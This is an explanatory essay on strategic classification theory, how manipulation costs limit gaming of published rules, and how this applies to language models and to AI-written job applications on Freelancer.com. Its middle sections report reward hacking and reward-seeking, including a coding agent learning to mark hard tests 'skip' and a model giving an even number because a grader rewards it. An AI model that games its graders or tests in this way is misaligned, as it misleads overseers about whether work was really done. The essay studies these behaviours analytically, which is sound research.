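# Does Gaming Still Have a Cost When AI Systems Can Change Their Outputs Almost Freely?

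## What does strategic classification assume about the cost of gaming?

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about how to judge people who know the rule and can change what the judge sees. When a bank scores loan applicants, a school ranks candidates, or a website filters out spam, the people being judged learn something about the rule and adjust to it. The adjustment is gaming if it wins a better verdict without improving anything the evaluator cares about. The theory shows how an evaluator can publish a rule and still judge fairly well, but it assumes that gaming costs the gamer something. An AI model can write one answer about as easily as another, so whether the assumption holds for AI models depends on exactly what is assumed.

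The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books at home should help an admissions office predict how well applicants will do. But books are cheap, and once parents learn that the number counts, they can buy books nobody will read, and the number stops predicting much. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Schools can't rely on keeping the rule secret, because rules leak, outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and some regulators demand openness. So Hardt and colleagues asked how well a school can do with a rule that everybody knows.

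### The game between Jury and Contestant

They set the problem up as a game. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible applicant either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has true features x, reads the rule, and may present other features y instead, at a manipulation cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

and the best response is whichever y makes this largest. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants who get the verdict that their original features deserved. Buying books changes what Jury sees and leaves the pupil exactly as before.

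An applicant will game only if it raises their payoff. Someone whom Jury would accept anyway has nothing to gain, so they don't change anything. Someone whom Jury would reject gets −1 by doing nothing and 1 − c(x, y) by moving from x to an acceptable y, so they gain by moving only if c(x, y) is below 2, the difference between the payoffs for rejection (−1) and acceptance (+1).

Suppose a book costs 0.04 on this scale, so that fifty books cost 2, and the school wants families who really own at least 100. If it publishes a cutoff of 100, every family with at least 51 will buy enough books to reach it, and the school will admit far too many. If it publishes a cutoff of 149, a family with 100 books needs 49 more, pays 1.96 and gets in, while a family with 99 needs fifty, which is not worth the money. The higher cutoff offsets the gaming, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted, but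 honest families may have to buy as many as 49 books they have no use for.

Raising the cutoff works only if the school knows what books cost. If they cost half as much as it thinks, the cutoff of 149 lets in everyone with 50 or more, and the right cutoff would have been 199. The size of the prize matters too. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed gain of 2 with an arbitrary gain r, which can vary between applicants and can be negative, since some people prefer the negative verdict. (The paper's example is Covid testing, which some workers without paid leave preferred to avoid.) An applicant with a positive r games when the cost is below r. Doubling the prize therefore does the same damage as halving the cost, so it is hard to tell whether a cost will deter gaming without knowing what the applicant stands to gain.

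The field still sets up its problem this way a decade later. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which questions how rationally people respond to classifiers, starts from the same game. Podimata's survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), defines the agent's utility in general form as the value of the verdict minus the cost of the change. Most of the work it covers assumes that agents choose the best response and that the evaluator knows their cost function and lacks only their original features.

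### What the main theorem guarantees

Hardt and colleagues measure a classifier against the strategic maximum, which is the highest accuracy that any published classifier can reach once every applicant has made a best response. Their positive result covers separable costs, meaning costs of the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns each state a number that does not depend on how the applicant got there. The cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the number for 100 minus the number for 50, and throwing books away is free. A linear cost, where each feature has its own cost per unit, is another example. The definition also requires that everyone have some option that costs nothing, so that an applicant can always decline to game.

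For such costs, an efficient algorithm comes within any chosen margin ε of the strategic maximum, with high probability, given enough labelled examples and a description of the cost function. Applicants can move for free to any state with the same or lower cost, so they can get around any criterion other than cost for free. Jury may as well accept everyone whose presented state has a cost of at least s. Anyone whose true state falls short of s by less than 2 will then move up to it, so the people who get in are those with c₁(x) above s − 2. The algorithm tries the possible cutoffs on the labelled examples, counts the mistakes each would make after gaming, and keeps the one with the fewest.

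Under the condition in the proof, about 400,000 labelled cases are enough to come within ten percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence. Bounds of this kind usually overstate the number needed, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

The theorem holds whatever the true pattern in the data, even if that pattern is computationally infeasible to learn, because the algorithm never learns it. Gaming erases every distinction that isn't reflected in the cost of gaming, so the algorithm only has to learn where to put one cutoff. Suppose half the pupils in a population will do well, and what separates them from the rest is how much they say they read, which anyone can misreport freely. The number of books at home is unrelated to how well they do. The best rule anyone can publish is then right about half the time. The algorithm will find a rule that is also right about half the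 time, which satisfies the theorem.

So the guarantee is only of accuracy close to the best that the cost structure allows, which may be excellent or worthless. The strategic maximum depends on how costly it is to change one's features, and on whether that cost falls mainly on the people who ought to fail. A cost of zero is the extreme case. Even this limited guarantee doesn't extend to costs in general, since Hardt and colleagues prove that closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard (no efficient method exists unless P = NP), even when the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and Jury knows every correct label.

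### Review spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post short "tips" about places. The data contain 7,076 tips, half of them spam, and the experiment used the 15 most informative of 60 features.

A spammer can change nearly anything about a tip with a few keystrokes, but some changes defeat the purpose of the message. A tip without its link or phone number sells nothing, and few people read a tip on the page of a badly rated place. Hardt and colleagues therefore made it costly to reduce the number of links, phone numbers and email addresses (a coefficient of −1) or to raise the number of followers (a coefficient of 1), and much less costly to raise the number of words or capital letters (0.1). They call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

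They then gave their algorithm the wrong cost function. The simulated spammers' actual cost combined this linear cost with a squared-distance term, but the algorithm used only the linear part, with random noise in the coefficients. They also varied the amount of gaming. With "t units of gaming", a spammer would move a distance t in the direction of the cost vector, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming. In the published curves, the strategic algorithm outperforms the support vector machine even when spammers game only a little and the assumed cost is far from the actual one.

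A later re-run puts numbers on this and is less flattering. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, rebuilt the Apontador setting and compared several classifiers:

| Classifier | Spammers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, blind to gaming | do not game | 81% |
| Ordinary, blind to gaming | game | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm | game, at almost exactly the assumed cost | about 69% |
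| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm | game, at a cost further from the assumed one | falls to 50% |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld's method | game | about 80% |

On data that are half spam, random guessing would score 50%. That fall is hard to reconcile with the robustness in the original curves. Levanon and Rosenfeld did have a competing method to promote, and theirs had the advantage of training on the same cost function that the simulated spammers used. Still, the pattern makes sense, because under a purely linear cost a spammer can move in some directions at no cost, and a classifier built on wrong assumptions about those directions has little protection left.

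Strategic classification depends heavily on the evaluator knowing the cost of gaming. Levanon and Rosenfeld also ran a test on artificial data in which the evaluator assumed a cost four times the true one. Accuracy was 74%, compared with nearly 100% for a classifier given the true cost. Preparing for the worst cost in a plausible range raised accuracy to 91%. More recent work has begun to treat the cost as uncertain and affected by the evaluator's own conduct. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose current decisions change the future cost of gaming, and cites earlier evidence that lax oversight lowers that cost.

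### From applicants to language models

A language model is a policy, meaning that it takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each output it might give. Developers first train it to imitate text and then usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many sampled attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

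The grader may be a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people tend to prefer, or it may be a short program. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, uses a program that returns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise, the same two values that Jury assigns. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. An exploit is an output or a course of action that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. When a model games a reward or a test score, this is called reward hacking. The 2026 text of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the common warning that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

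The customary precaution is to keep the policy close to where it started. In the standard pipeline, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lays it out, developers freeze a copy of the model before reinforcement learning begins. This copy is the reference model. They then subtract from the reward a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines that quantity, for a new distribution p and a reference q, as

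KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, where the average follows the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference model gave a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Had the reference model already given that answer half the time, it would be log 2, or about 0.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the policy "must pay" for making unlikely outputs likely, which makes the KL penalty an obvious candidate for a manipulation cost. Some developers do without it, DAPO's among them.

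Hardt and colleagues' game carries over to AI systems. The published classifier becomes the grader or reward model, the altered features become a different output, and the label Jury wants to recover becomes whether the work is good.

The cost function c(x, y) fits AI models imperfectly in one respect. For a family that games by buying books, x is the number it owned beforehand, and c(x, y) is the cost of moving away from that number. A model has no output until it writes one, so its x has to be hypothetical, such as the answer it would have given without a grader or the answers its reference model tends to give. The size of the cost may depend on which is chosen.

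Podimata draws another distinction that also applies unchanged to AI systems, between features that cause the outcome and features that only correlate with it. A pupil who studies more to pass an entrance test becomes a better candidate, but one who changes schools to get a better class rank does not. Likewise, if a model changes its code so that the program works, the higher score is deserved. A change is gaming only if it raises the score without improving the work, and an evaluator would want that kind of change to be harder to make.

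In the spam experiment, altering a tip was costly because the spammer also wanted to sell something, and the altered tip did that less well. The typing itself was not what made it costly. Someone looking for a manipulation cost in a language model therefore has to ask what the model, or whatever shapes it, loses when one output replaces another.

### Who is doing the gaming?

It is clear who is gaming in a school, but with a trained model there are two candidates, and writers on the subject often switch between them.

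The training process searches for a best response to the grader, in the sense that reinforcement learning samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The model doesn't need to represent the grader for this to happen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training in these terms, using the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Patterns of behaviour that increase this reward tend to become more common, whether or not the developers intended them. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip", for example, and keep doing so without reasoning about reward.

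The other candidate is the trained model itself, when it infers what a test rewards and chooses its output to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. In its simplest example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

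To measure the tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and some other authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The gap between the two copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader. This gap tended to grow across checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, while the model's preference among the other authorities stayed comparatively flat. As a check, they also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The trend comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how common it is, but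 it is decent evidence that this second kind of agent exists and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency.

The two agents face different costs. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the cost is part of Contestant's payoff. It deters gaming because Contestant weighs it when choosing y, so a cost that fell on someone else would have no effect. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective, so it can affect which outputs training makes likely, but it does not apply to the answers a finished model gives on a safety test. A cap on how long the model may reason during that test can hinder a model that is trying to work out which answers the grader will score highly, but it has no effect on a training run that has already ended.

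## What happens to the guarantees when gaming becomes free?

If every change is free, publishing a rule amounts to publishing the answers. Suppose c(x, y) is zero for every x and y. If the classifier accepts even one set of features, every applicant will present those features and get in. If it accepts none, everybody fails. No other outcome is possible, so when a share p of the applicants is qualified, the strategic maximum is

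max(p, 1 − p),

which is the share of the larger class. A school where 90% of applicants are qualified can be right 90% of the time, but it would do just as well without reading any applications.

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues still holds when gaming is free. Zero cost is a separable cost (let c₁ and c₂ be the same constant), so their algorithm still comes close to the strategic maximum. But all applicants now have the same c₁, so the algorithm has only two cutoffs to try, one that everybody meets and an infinite one that nobody meets. It counts the labelled examples and gives every applicant the majority label.

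The guarantee can become worthless even when gaming still has a cost. This happens once every possible change costs less than the gain from being accepted, which is 2 in Hardt and colleagues' game. Anyone rejected can then gain by switching to accepted features, so the evaluator can only accept everyone or no one, as when changes are free. How low the cost must fall depends on how large a change the evaluator can require.

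### Raising the bar until the scale runs out

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that makes it easy to see what happens as the cost of gaming falls to zero. Everyone has a feature between 1 and 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0. Moving down is free, and moving up costs 1/3 per step.

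A cutoff of 52 is perfectly accurate. Reaching it costs someone at 50 two-thirds of the prize, so they gain by moving. It would cost someone at 49 the whole prize, so they don't move.

Braverman and Garg consider only that cost, but the same arithmetic works for lower costs. If a step costs 1/k, people will climb at most k − 1 steps, so the cutoff that separates the two groups is 49 + k. The table assumes all 100 values are equally common.

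| Cost per step | Best cutoff | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy minus costs of the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 52 | nobody | 100% | 99% |
| 1/30 | 79 | nobody | 100% | 85.5% |
| 1/51 | 100 | nobody | 100% | 75% |
| 1/60 | 100 | 41 to 49 | 91% | about 70% |
| 1/100 | 50 or below | 1 to 49 | 51% | 51% |

Between the first row and the third, the cost of gaming falls by a factor of seventeen and accuracy doesn't change. At 1/60 per step, the evaluator would need a cutoff of 109, which is above the top of the scale. At 1/100, the evaluator can no longer tell anybody apart, because even a person at the very bottom can climb all 99 steps for 0.99, only slightly less than acceptance is worth.

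In Braverman and Garg's example, the required number of books rises as books get cheaper, until it exceeds what a study can hold. Any test with a maximum score has the same limit. If a coding model can easily get every test in a suite to pass, the evaluator cannot require a higher score.

The last column of the table shows what Braverman and Garg call efficiency, which is the accuracy of the verdicts minus the cost that qualified people pay to get theirs, averaged over the whole population. Money that unqualified people spend on gaming doesn't count. Efficiency falls from the start, because a higher cutoff makes a larger number of qualified people spend more to get the verdict they already deserved. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice a problem until the cutoff reached 100.

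### Making the prize smaller

With a fixed cutoff, one step can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. A randomised rule avoids this by giving each feature value its own probability of acceptance. Applicants know these probabilities when they choose what to present, but the draw comes afterwards. The gain from moving to another value is then only the difference between the two values' acceptance probabilities, and nobody moves if that difference is no more than the cost of moving.

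In Braverman and Garg's smallest example, half the population is unqualified and starts at 1, the other half is qualified and starts at 2, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Every fixed rule is right half the time, because those at 1 will always move up if doing so gets them accepted, which is worth 1 to them. A rule that accepts everyone who presents a 2, and accepts those who present a 1 with probability 0.5, does better. Moving up then gains 0.5 and costs 0.5, so people stay where they are, and the rule is right 75% of the time. For any cost c below 1, the same construction gives an accuracy of (1 + c)/2, which falls gradually to 50% as c goes to zero.

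Randomising also improves accuracy in the 100-value example. When a step costs 1/100, the evaluator can accept a person at x with a probability of x per cent. Each step up then adds one percentage point to the chance of acceptance and costs exactly that much, so nobody games, and accuracy is 75% instead of 51%. Lower costs require a flatter rule. At 1/1,000 per step, the probability can rise by only 9.9 points from one end of the scale to the other, and accuracy is about 53%. At zero cost the probability has to be the same for every value, because otherwise everyone would move to the value with the highest probability. Randomising therefore reduces the loss of accuracy while gaming has a cost, but doesn't help once gaming is free.

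Braverman and Garg prove that a rule of this kind is always among the most efficient, provided that costs are never negative, moving down is free, and a detour never costs less than the direct route. The proof takes any rule and calculates the best chance each person could get by gaming, minus what the gaming would cost. The evaluator then publishes a new rule that gives each person that chance without moving. Qualified people are no worse off, because whatever they lose in probability they save in cost, and unqualified people get in no more often than before. In the example where each step costs 1/60, the best such rule raises the probability evenly from zero at 20 to one at 80. Its efficiency is 85%, compared with 70% for the fixed cutoff. Its accuracy is also 85%, lower than the cutoff's 91%, so an evaluator who doesn't care what honest applicants spend would keep the cutoff.

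Higher manipulation costs therefore never lower the best attainable efficiency. Under the best rule for a low cost, nobody games. If the cost rises, still nobody games under that rule and the verdicts stay the same, so the evaluator can do at least as well as before. This result compares the best rules at different costs, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who keeps an old rule while the cost changes.

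Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. They show that the best randomised classifier is sometimes better than the best fixed one and never worse, because a fixed classifier is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. More usefully, they show that as training data grow, the learned classifier approaches the best one as fast as in ordinary classification without gaming.

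One of Braverman and Garg's examples seems to show that randomising can separate people who can swap places for free, but the result depends on how the paper assumes applicants choose. A third of the population is unqualified and sits at 1, and the rest are qualified and sit at 2 or 3. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, while reaching 3 costs 0.9. The rule always accepts a 3, never accepts a 2, and accepts a 1 with probability 0.1. According to the paper, those at 2 move to 3, those at 1 stay put, and accuracy is about 97%. But people at 1 and people at 2 have the same two sensible options, presenting a 1 or presenting a 3, and both are worth 0.1 after costs. The two groups behave differently only because the paper's applicants pick the highest acceptance probability they can profitably reach, instead of the highest payoff after costs. It would be unwise to count on this, and the separation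 also requires a third option that is costly to reach.

Randomising also tempts the evaluator to abandon it. Once nobody games, the evaluator can see everyone's true features and would do better by quietly switching to a plain cutoff at 50. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that beats the best fixed rule on accuracy creates this temptation. If applicants expect the switch, they will start gaming again. Keeping to the randomised rule should be easier with a grading program, which follows whatever probabilities its developers write into it. Randomising may also conflict with laws that require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

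One suggested alternative is to make the features themselves noisier, for instance by restricting what the evaluator sees. An evaluator can more easily commit to not having information than to ignoring it. In some constructed cases, a fixed cutoff is more accurate with noise than without. This approach also fails when gaming is free, because everyone changes their features to whatever gives the best odds, and the only differences left to observe are noise.

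### Getting the cost wrong

A school that overestimates the price of books sets its cutoff too low and admits too many. Underestimating the price can do as much damage. On the 100-value scale, an evaluator who thinks a step costs 1/30 when it really costs 1/3 publishes a cutoff of 79, and the qualified people between 50 and 76 decide that reaching it isn't worth the cost. Accuracy is 73%, the same as when the evaluator thinks a step costs 1/3 and it really costs 1/30.

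So it is not safe to assume that gaming has a low cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, make the same point about deliberately underestimating the cost. Some gaming helps the evaluator, because a qualified person whom the rule would wrongly reject can change their features and be accepted. A rule designed for a lower cost than the real one sets the threshold too high for that person to reach.

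They study an evaluator who must commit to one linear classifier and cannot revise it. Their main negative result applies to any two cost functions that weigh the features differently, however slightly. For some population, each cost has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one cost does badly under the other. The error rates for the two possible mix-ups add up to 100%, so if they are equal, mistaking either cost for the other leaves the evaluator with 50% accuracy.

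Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld choose that population to be as awkward as possible, so the result shows only that no general guarantee exists. Their other calculation is more informative about ordinary cases. It uses two groups of equal size whose features follow bell curves, and it gives the exact loss of accuracy from assuming the wrong cost. With a single feature, the loss depends on the gap between how far the evaluator expects people to move and how far they actually move. People move up to the prize divided by the cost per unit, so the gap is

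prize × | 1/(assumed cost) − 1/(true cost) |.

Suppose the two groups are centered at −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a prize of 1. An evaluator that knows the cost of gaming is right 97.7% of the time. If it believes moving one unit costs 1 when the true cost is 1/3, it expects people to move by 1 but they move by 3, and its accuracy falls to 75%. If it believes the cost is 1/100 when the true cost is 1/102, it expects people to move by 100 but they move by 102, and its accuracy again falls to 75%. The evaluator has to be wrong by a factor of three to lose this much accuracy at the higher cost, but by only 2% at the lower cost.

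The features in this model have no maximum, so an evaluator with perfect knowledge can always raise the threshold far enough, and a low manipulation cost does no harm by itself. But nobody knows a manipulation cost to within 2%, least of all for a language model, where it isn't obvious what the cost consists of.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose listing all the costs that seem plausible and choosing the classifier whose worst result across the list is best. They give efficient algorithms for this and a bound on the resulting error. The bound contains a constant that must be at least as large as the classifier's sensitivity to gaming under every listed cost. That sensitivity grows without limit as the cost of changing a feature the classifier uses goes to zero, so their framework allows only positive costs. A classifier can keep the constant small by giving no weight to low-cost features, which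 is sensible as long as some high-cost features remain.

### Retraining instead of predicting

An evaluator that can try more than once may not need to know the cost of gaming. It can publish a rule, watch what people do, fit a new rule to the new data, and repeat. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they are about, and it includes strategic classification as a special case. One of its central questions is when this process reaches a stable point, meaning a model that would stay the same if it were retrained on the data it produces.

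*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the standard condition. Retraining converges if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. β and γ describe the loss function the evaluator minimises. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) The loss must be smooth and strongly convex for β and γ to exist.

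The manipulation cost enters through ε. Suppose applicants want a high score θ·y, where θ is the vector of the model's weights, and changing x to y costs them (k/2)‖y − x‖². The benefit of moving a little further is θ and the cost of doing so is k(y − x), so the best response is

y = x + θ/k.

Everyone shifts by θ/k, so a change in the weights θ changes the shift by 1/k times as much. The sensitivity ε is therefore 1/k, and the condition becomes k > β/γ. Since β is never smaller than γ, k must be greater than 1 whatever the loss function. Halving the cost k doubles the sensitivity, and the guarantee no longer holds once k falls to β/γ or below.

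Suppose the average family owns 100 books, and each year a school sets its benchmark θ to the average number it saw the year before. Parents respond to a benchmark of θ by adding θ/k books to their original collection. If k is 2, the benchmark goes from 100 to 150 to 175 and settles at 200. If k is 1/2, it goes from 100 to 300 to 700 to 1,500 and never settles, because parents respond to each increase in the benchmark with an increase twice as large.

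Plain retraining slows down before the ratio εβ/γ reaches the limit of 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − εβ/γ). In the toy example, lowering k from 2 to 1.01 multiplies the rounds needed by about fifty. The paper gives a better method that works at a ratio of exactly 1 if the evaluator will accept a rough answer, but its guarantee doesn't cover higher ratios.

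The condition is sufficient for convergence, but retraining may still converge in some cases that violate it. Earlier work does contain examples where retraining diverges once the ratio exceeds 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also reports that a stable model, the kind retraining converges to, need not be the best one. An evaluator can reach a point where retraining no longer changes anything and still make many mistakes that a different rule would avoid.

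### Free moves with limited reach

Free gaming does not always break the guarantees. Suppose each person on the 100-value scale can move up ten steps at no cost but cannot move any further. A cutoff of 60 is then perfectly accurate, because people at 50 can reach it while people at 49 can only get to 59. Efficiency is also 100%, because the qualified people between 50 and 59 move up at no cost. An evaluator would prefer this to any of the costs in the table.

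Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study such cases in general. They represent each possible set of features as a point and connect two points if a person at one could present the other. In their free-edge model, moving along one connection costs nothing, but moving along a second costs infinitely much. Against a fixed classifier, people behave as they would if each connection cost the full value of being accepted, assuming they make moves that just break even. In both cases, rejected applicants move to an accepted neighbour if they have one and otherwise stay put. The cost of a permitted move therefore doesn't affect the evaluator's accuracy, as long as the forbidden moves are impossible.

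When gaming is free, the guarantee depends on the number of neighbours, meaning the other sets of features a person could switch to. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an evaluator who judges people one at a time and has a list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes even with gaming. If no set of features has more than Δ neighbours and there are N candidates, their algorithm makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes, no matter how many people it judges. It accepts a set of features whenever at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates would, and after each mistake it discards at least that fraction of them. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 83 mistakes for ten neighbours and about 6,900 for 1,000 neighbours.

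No fixed-rule method can avoid the dependence on Δ. The proof uses a hub connected to Δ outer points. Each outer point has one candidate rule, which accepts only that point. If the evaluator accepts the hub, an unqualified person from any outer point can move there and be accepted, without the evaluator seeing which point they came from. If it accepts an outer point, it can wrongly accept an unqualified person already there. If it accepts nothing, it wrongly rejects a qualified person at the hub. So every choice can lead to a mistake, and each mistake rules out at most one candidate. The evaluator may therefore make Δ − 1 mistakes before it finds the right rule.

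The guarantee is also relative, like Hardt and colleagues'. It assumes that some candidate rule works despite the gaming (a more general version compares the evaluator with the best candidate available). If every point were connected to every other, every rule would again accept either everyone or no one.

Randomised verdicts help little here, because when a move is free, even a tiny improvement in the odds makes it worthwhile. Ahmadi and colleagues show that in the worst case, randomising can at most halve the dependence on Δ. They get much better results when the evaluator makes the random draw before people respond and lets them see the result. The evaluator's average number of mistakes then approaches that of the best candidate rule, whatever Δ is. One of their algorithms occasionally accepts everybody, so that nobody has a reason to game and the evaluator sees people's true features.

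Reach can be as hard to know as cost. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies an evaluator that doesn't know each person's reach, which varies from person to person. If people can move in any direction up to their own maximum distance, and the evaluator sees where each person started before picking a rule, it can eliminate half of the remaining candidate rules with every mistake. With 1,000 candidates, it would make at most about ten mistakes. If people's options are less regular, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even when the evaluator sees both the original and the altered features.

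A language model can type almost any text, so any limit on gaming would have to come from something else, such as evidence it cannot fake or a good answer it cannot find. Shao and colleagues give the example of a teacher who sets a take-home essay. She knows from class roughly how able her students are, but she has to grade what they hand in, and they may have had help from their parents, Google or ChatGPT.

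## What happened when language models made writing nearly free for people?

Employers who read cover letters have much the same problem as the teacher with her take-home essay. They want to know how well an applicant would do the job, but they can't see how the applicant wrote the letter. Until late 2022, tailoring a letter to a particular job took some time. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone could get a tailored letter in seconds. Job applications therefore offer a rare chance to see what happens in a real market when manipulation suddenly takes much less effort.

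### When does a costly letter tell an employer anything?

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative when it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose an employer can't tell able applicants from less able ones, and an applicant gains $100 by passing for able. Each unit of work tailoring the cover letter to the job costs an able applicant $10 of effort and a less able one $25. If the employer treats everyone with at least four units as able, a less able applicant would have to spend $100 to gain $100, so they have no reason to do it. An able applicant spends $40 and gains $60 overall. The letter sorts the two groups perfectly, even if the tailoring itself is of no use to the employer.

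The table shows what happens when a writing tool changes these costs.

| Cost per unit, able | Cost per unit, less able | Units the employer must require | Total cost to an able applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $25 | 4 | $40 |
| $1 | $2.50 | 40 | $40 |
| $4 | $5 | 20 | $80 |
| $5 | $5 | no number works | – |

In the second row, writing costs everyone a tenth as much. The employer asks for ten times as much and learns the same thing as before, provided that a letter can hold 40 units of tailoring. In the last row, writing costs more than in the second, but the letter is useless because the cost is the same for able and less able applicants. Any requirement that deters the less able also deters the able. So the evaluator has to consider how much gaming costs, and that cost has to differ between the people the evaluator wants to tell apart.

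Hardt and colleagues' game also has such a difference, but it comes from where people start, since families with more books at home have fewer to buy. Spence's applicants all start with a blank page, but some find writing harder than others. That makes his version easier to apply to a language model.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal engaged with the job post, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

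Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. (Bids ranged from $30 to $250.) Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to tailor it better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

The average time was only about a minute and a half, but even that could be informative because the expected reward was also small. With 29 applications per job and an average winning bid of $113, an average application brought in less than $4, and the worker still had to do the job to earn it.

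In applications from late March to July 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $14.85. Tailoring scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each point fell even more, by almost two thirds. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well, although time spent on the application still did. The website had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

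These results come from records of what people did, which can't show whom employers would have hired if only the effort of writing had changed. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, and simulated a version in which proposals take no effort to write and carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay, so they are at a disadvantage when employers have little except price to judge by. Average wages fall by 5%, but the combined gain to workers and employers falls by only 1%, partly because employers pay less for the weaker workers they get.

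The model estimates workers' ability from how much they bid and how long they spent on their proposals, not from a direct measurement, so the 19% and 14% figures depend on the model being roughly right. The simulation also removes the signal completely, while real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the launch of the website's AI tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, which allowed a comparison with everyone else. Using it improved tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had been least tailored gained most. In Spence's terms, the tool narrowed the difference in cost between good and bad writers.

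After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters, but the fall also affected letters written without it, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the launch.

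Employers relied more on work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the website's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favours established workers over newcomers. Work histories may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

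Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or job completion during the five months after the launch. This doesn't refute the simulation, which assumes a complete loss of the signal and predicts only modest changes in wages and total hiring. But researchers have so far only predicted damage to the market as a whole, whereas they have observed the loss of trust in letters.

### Can recruiters tell?

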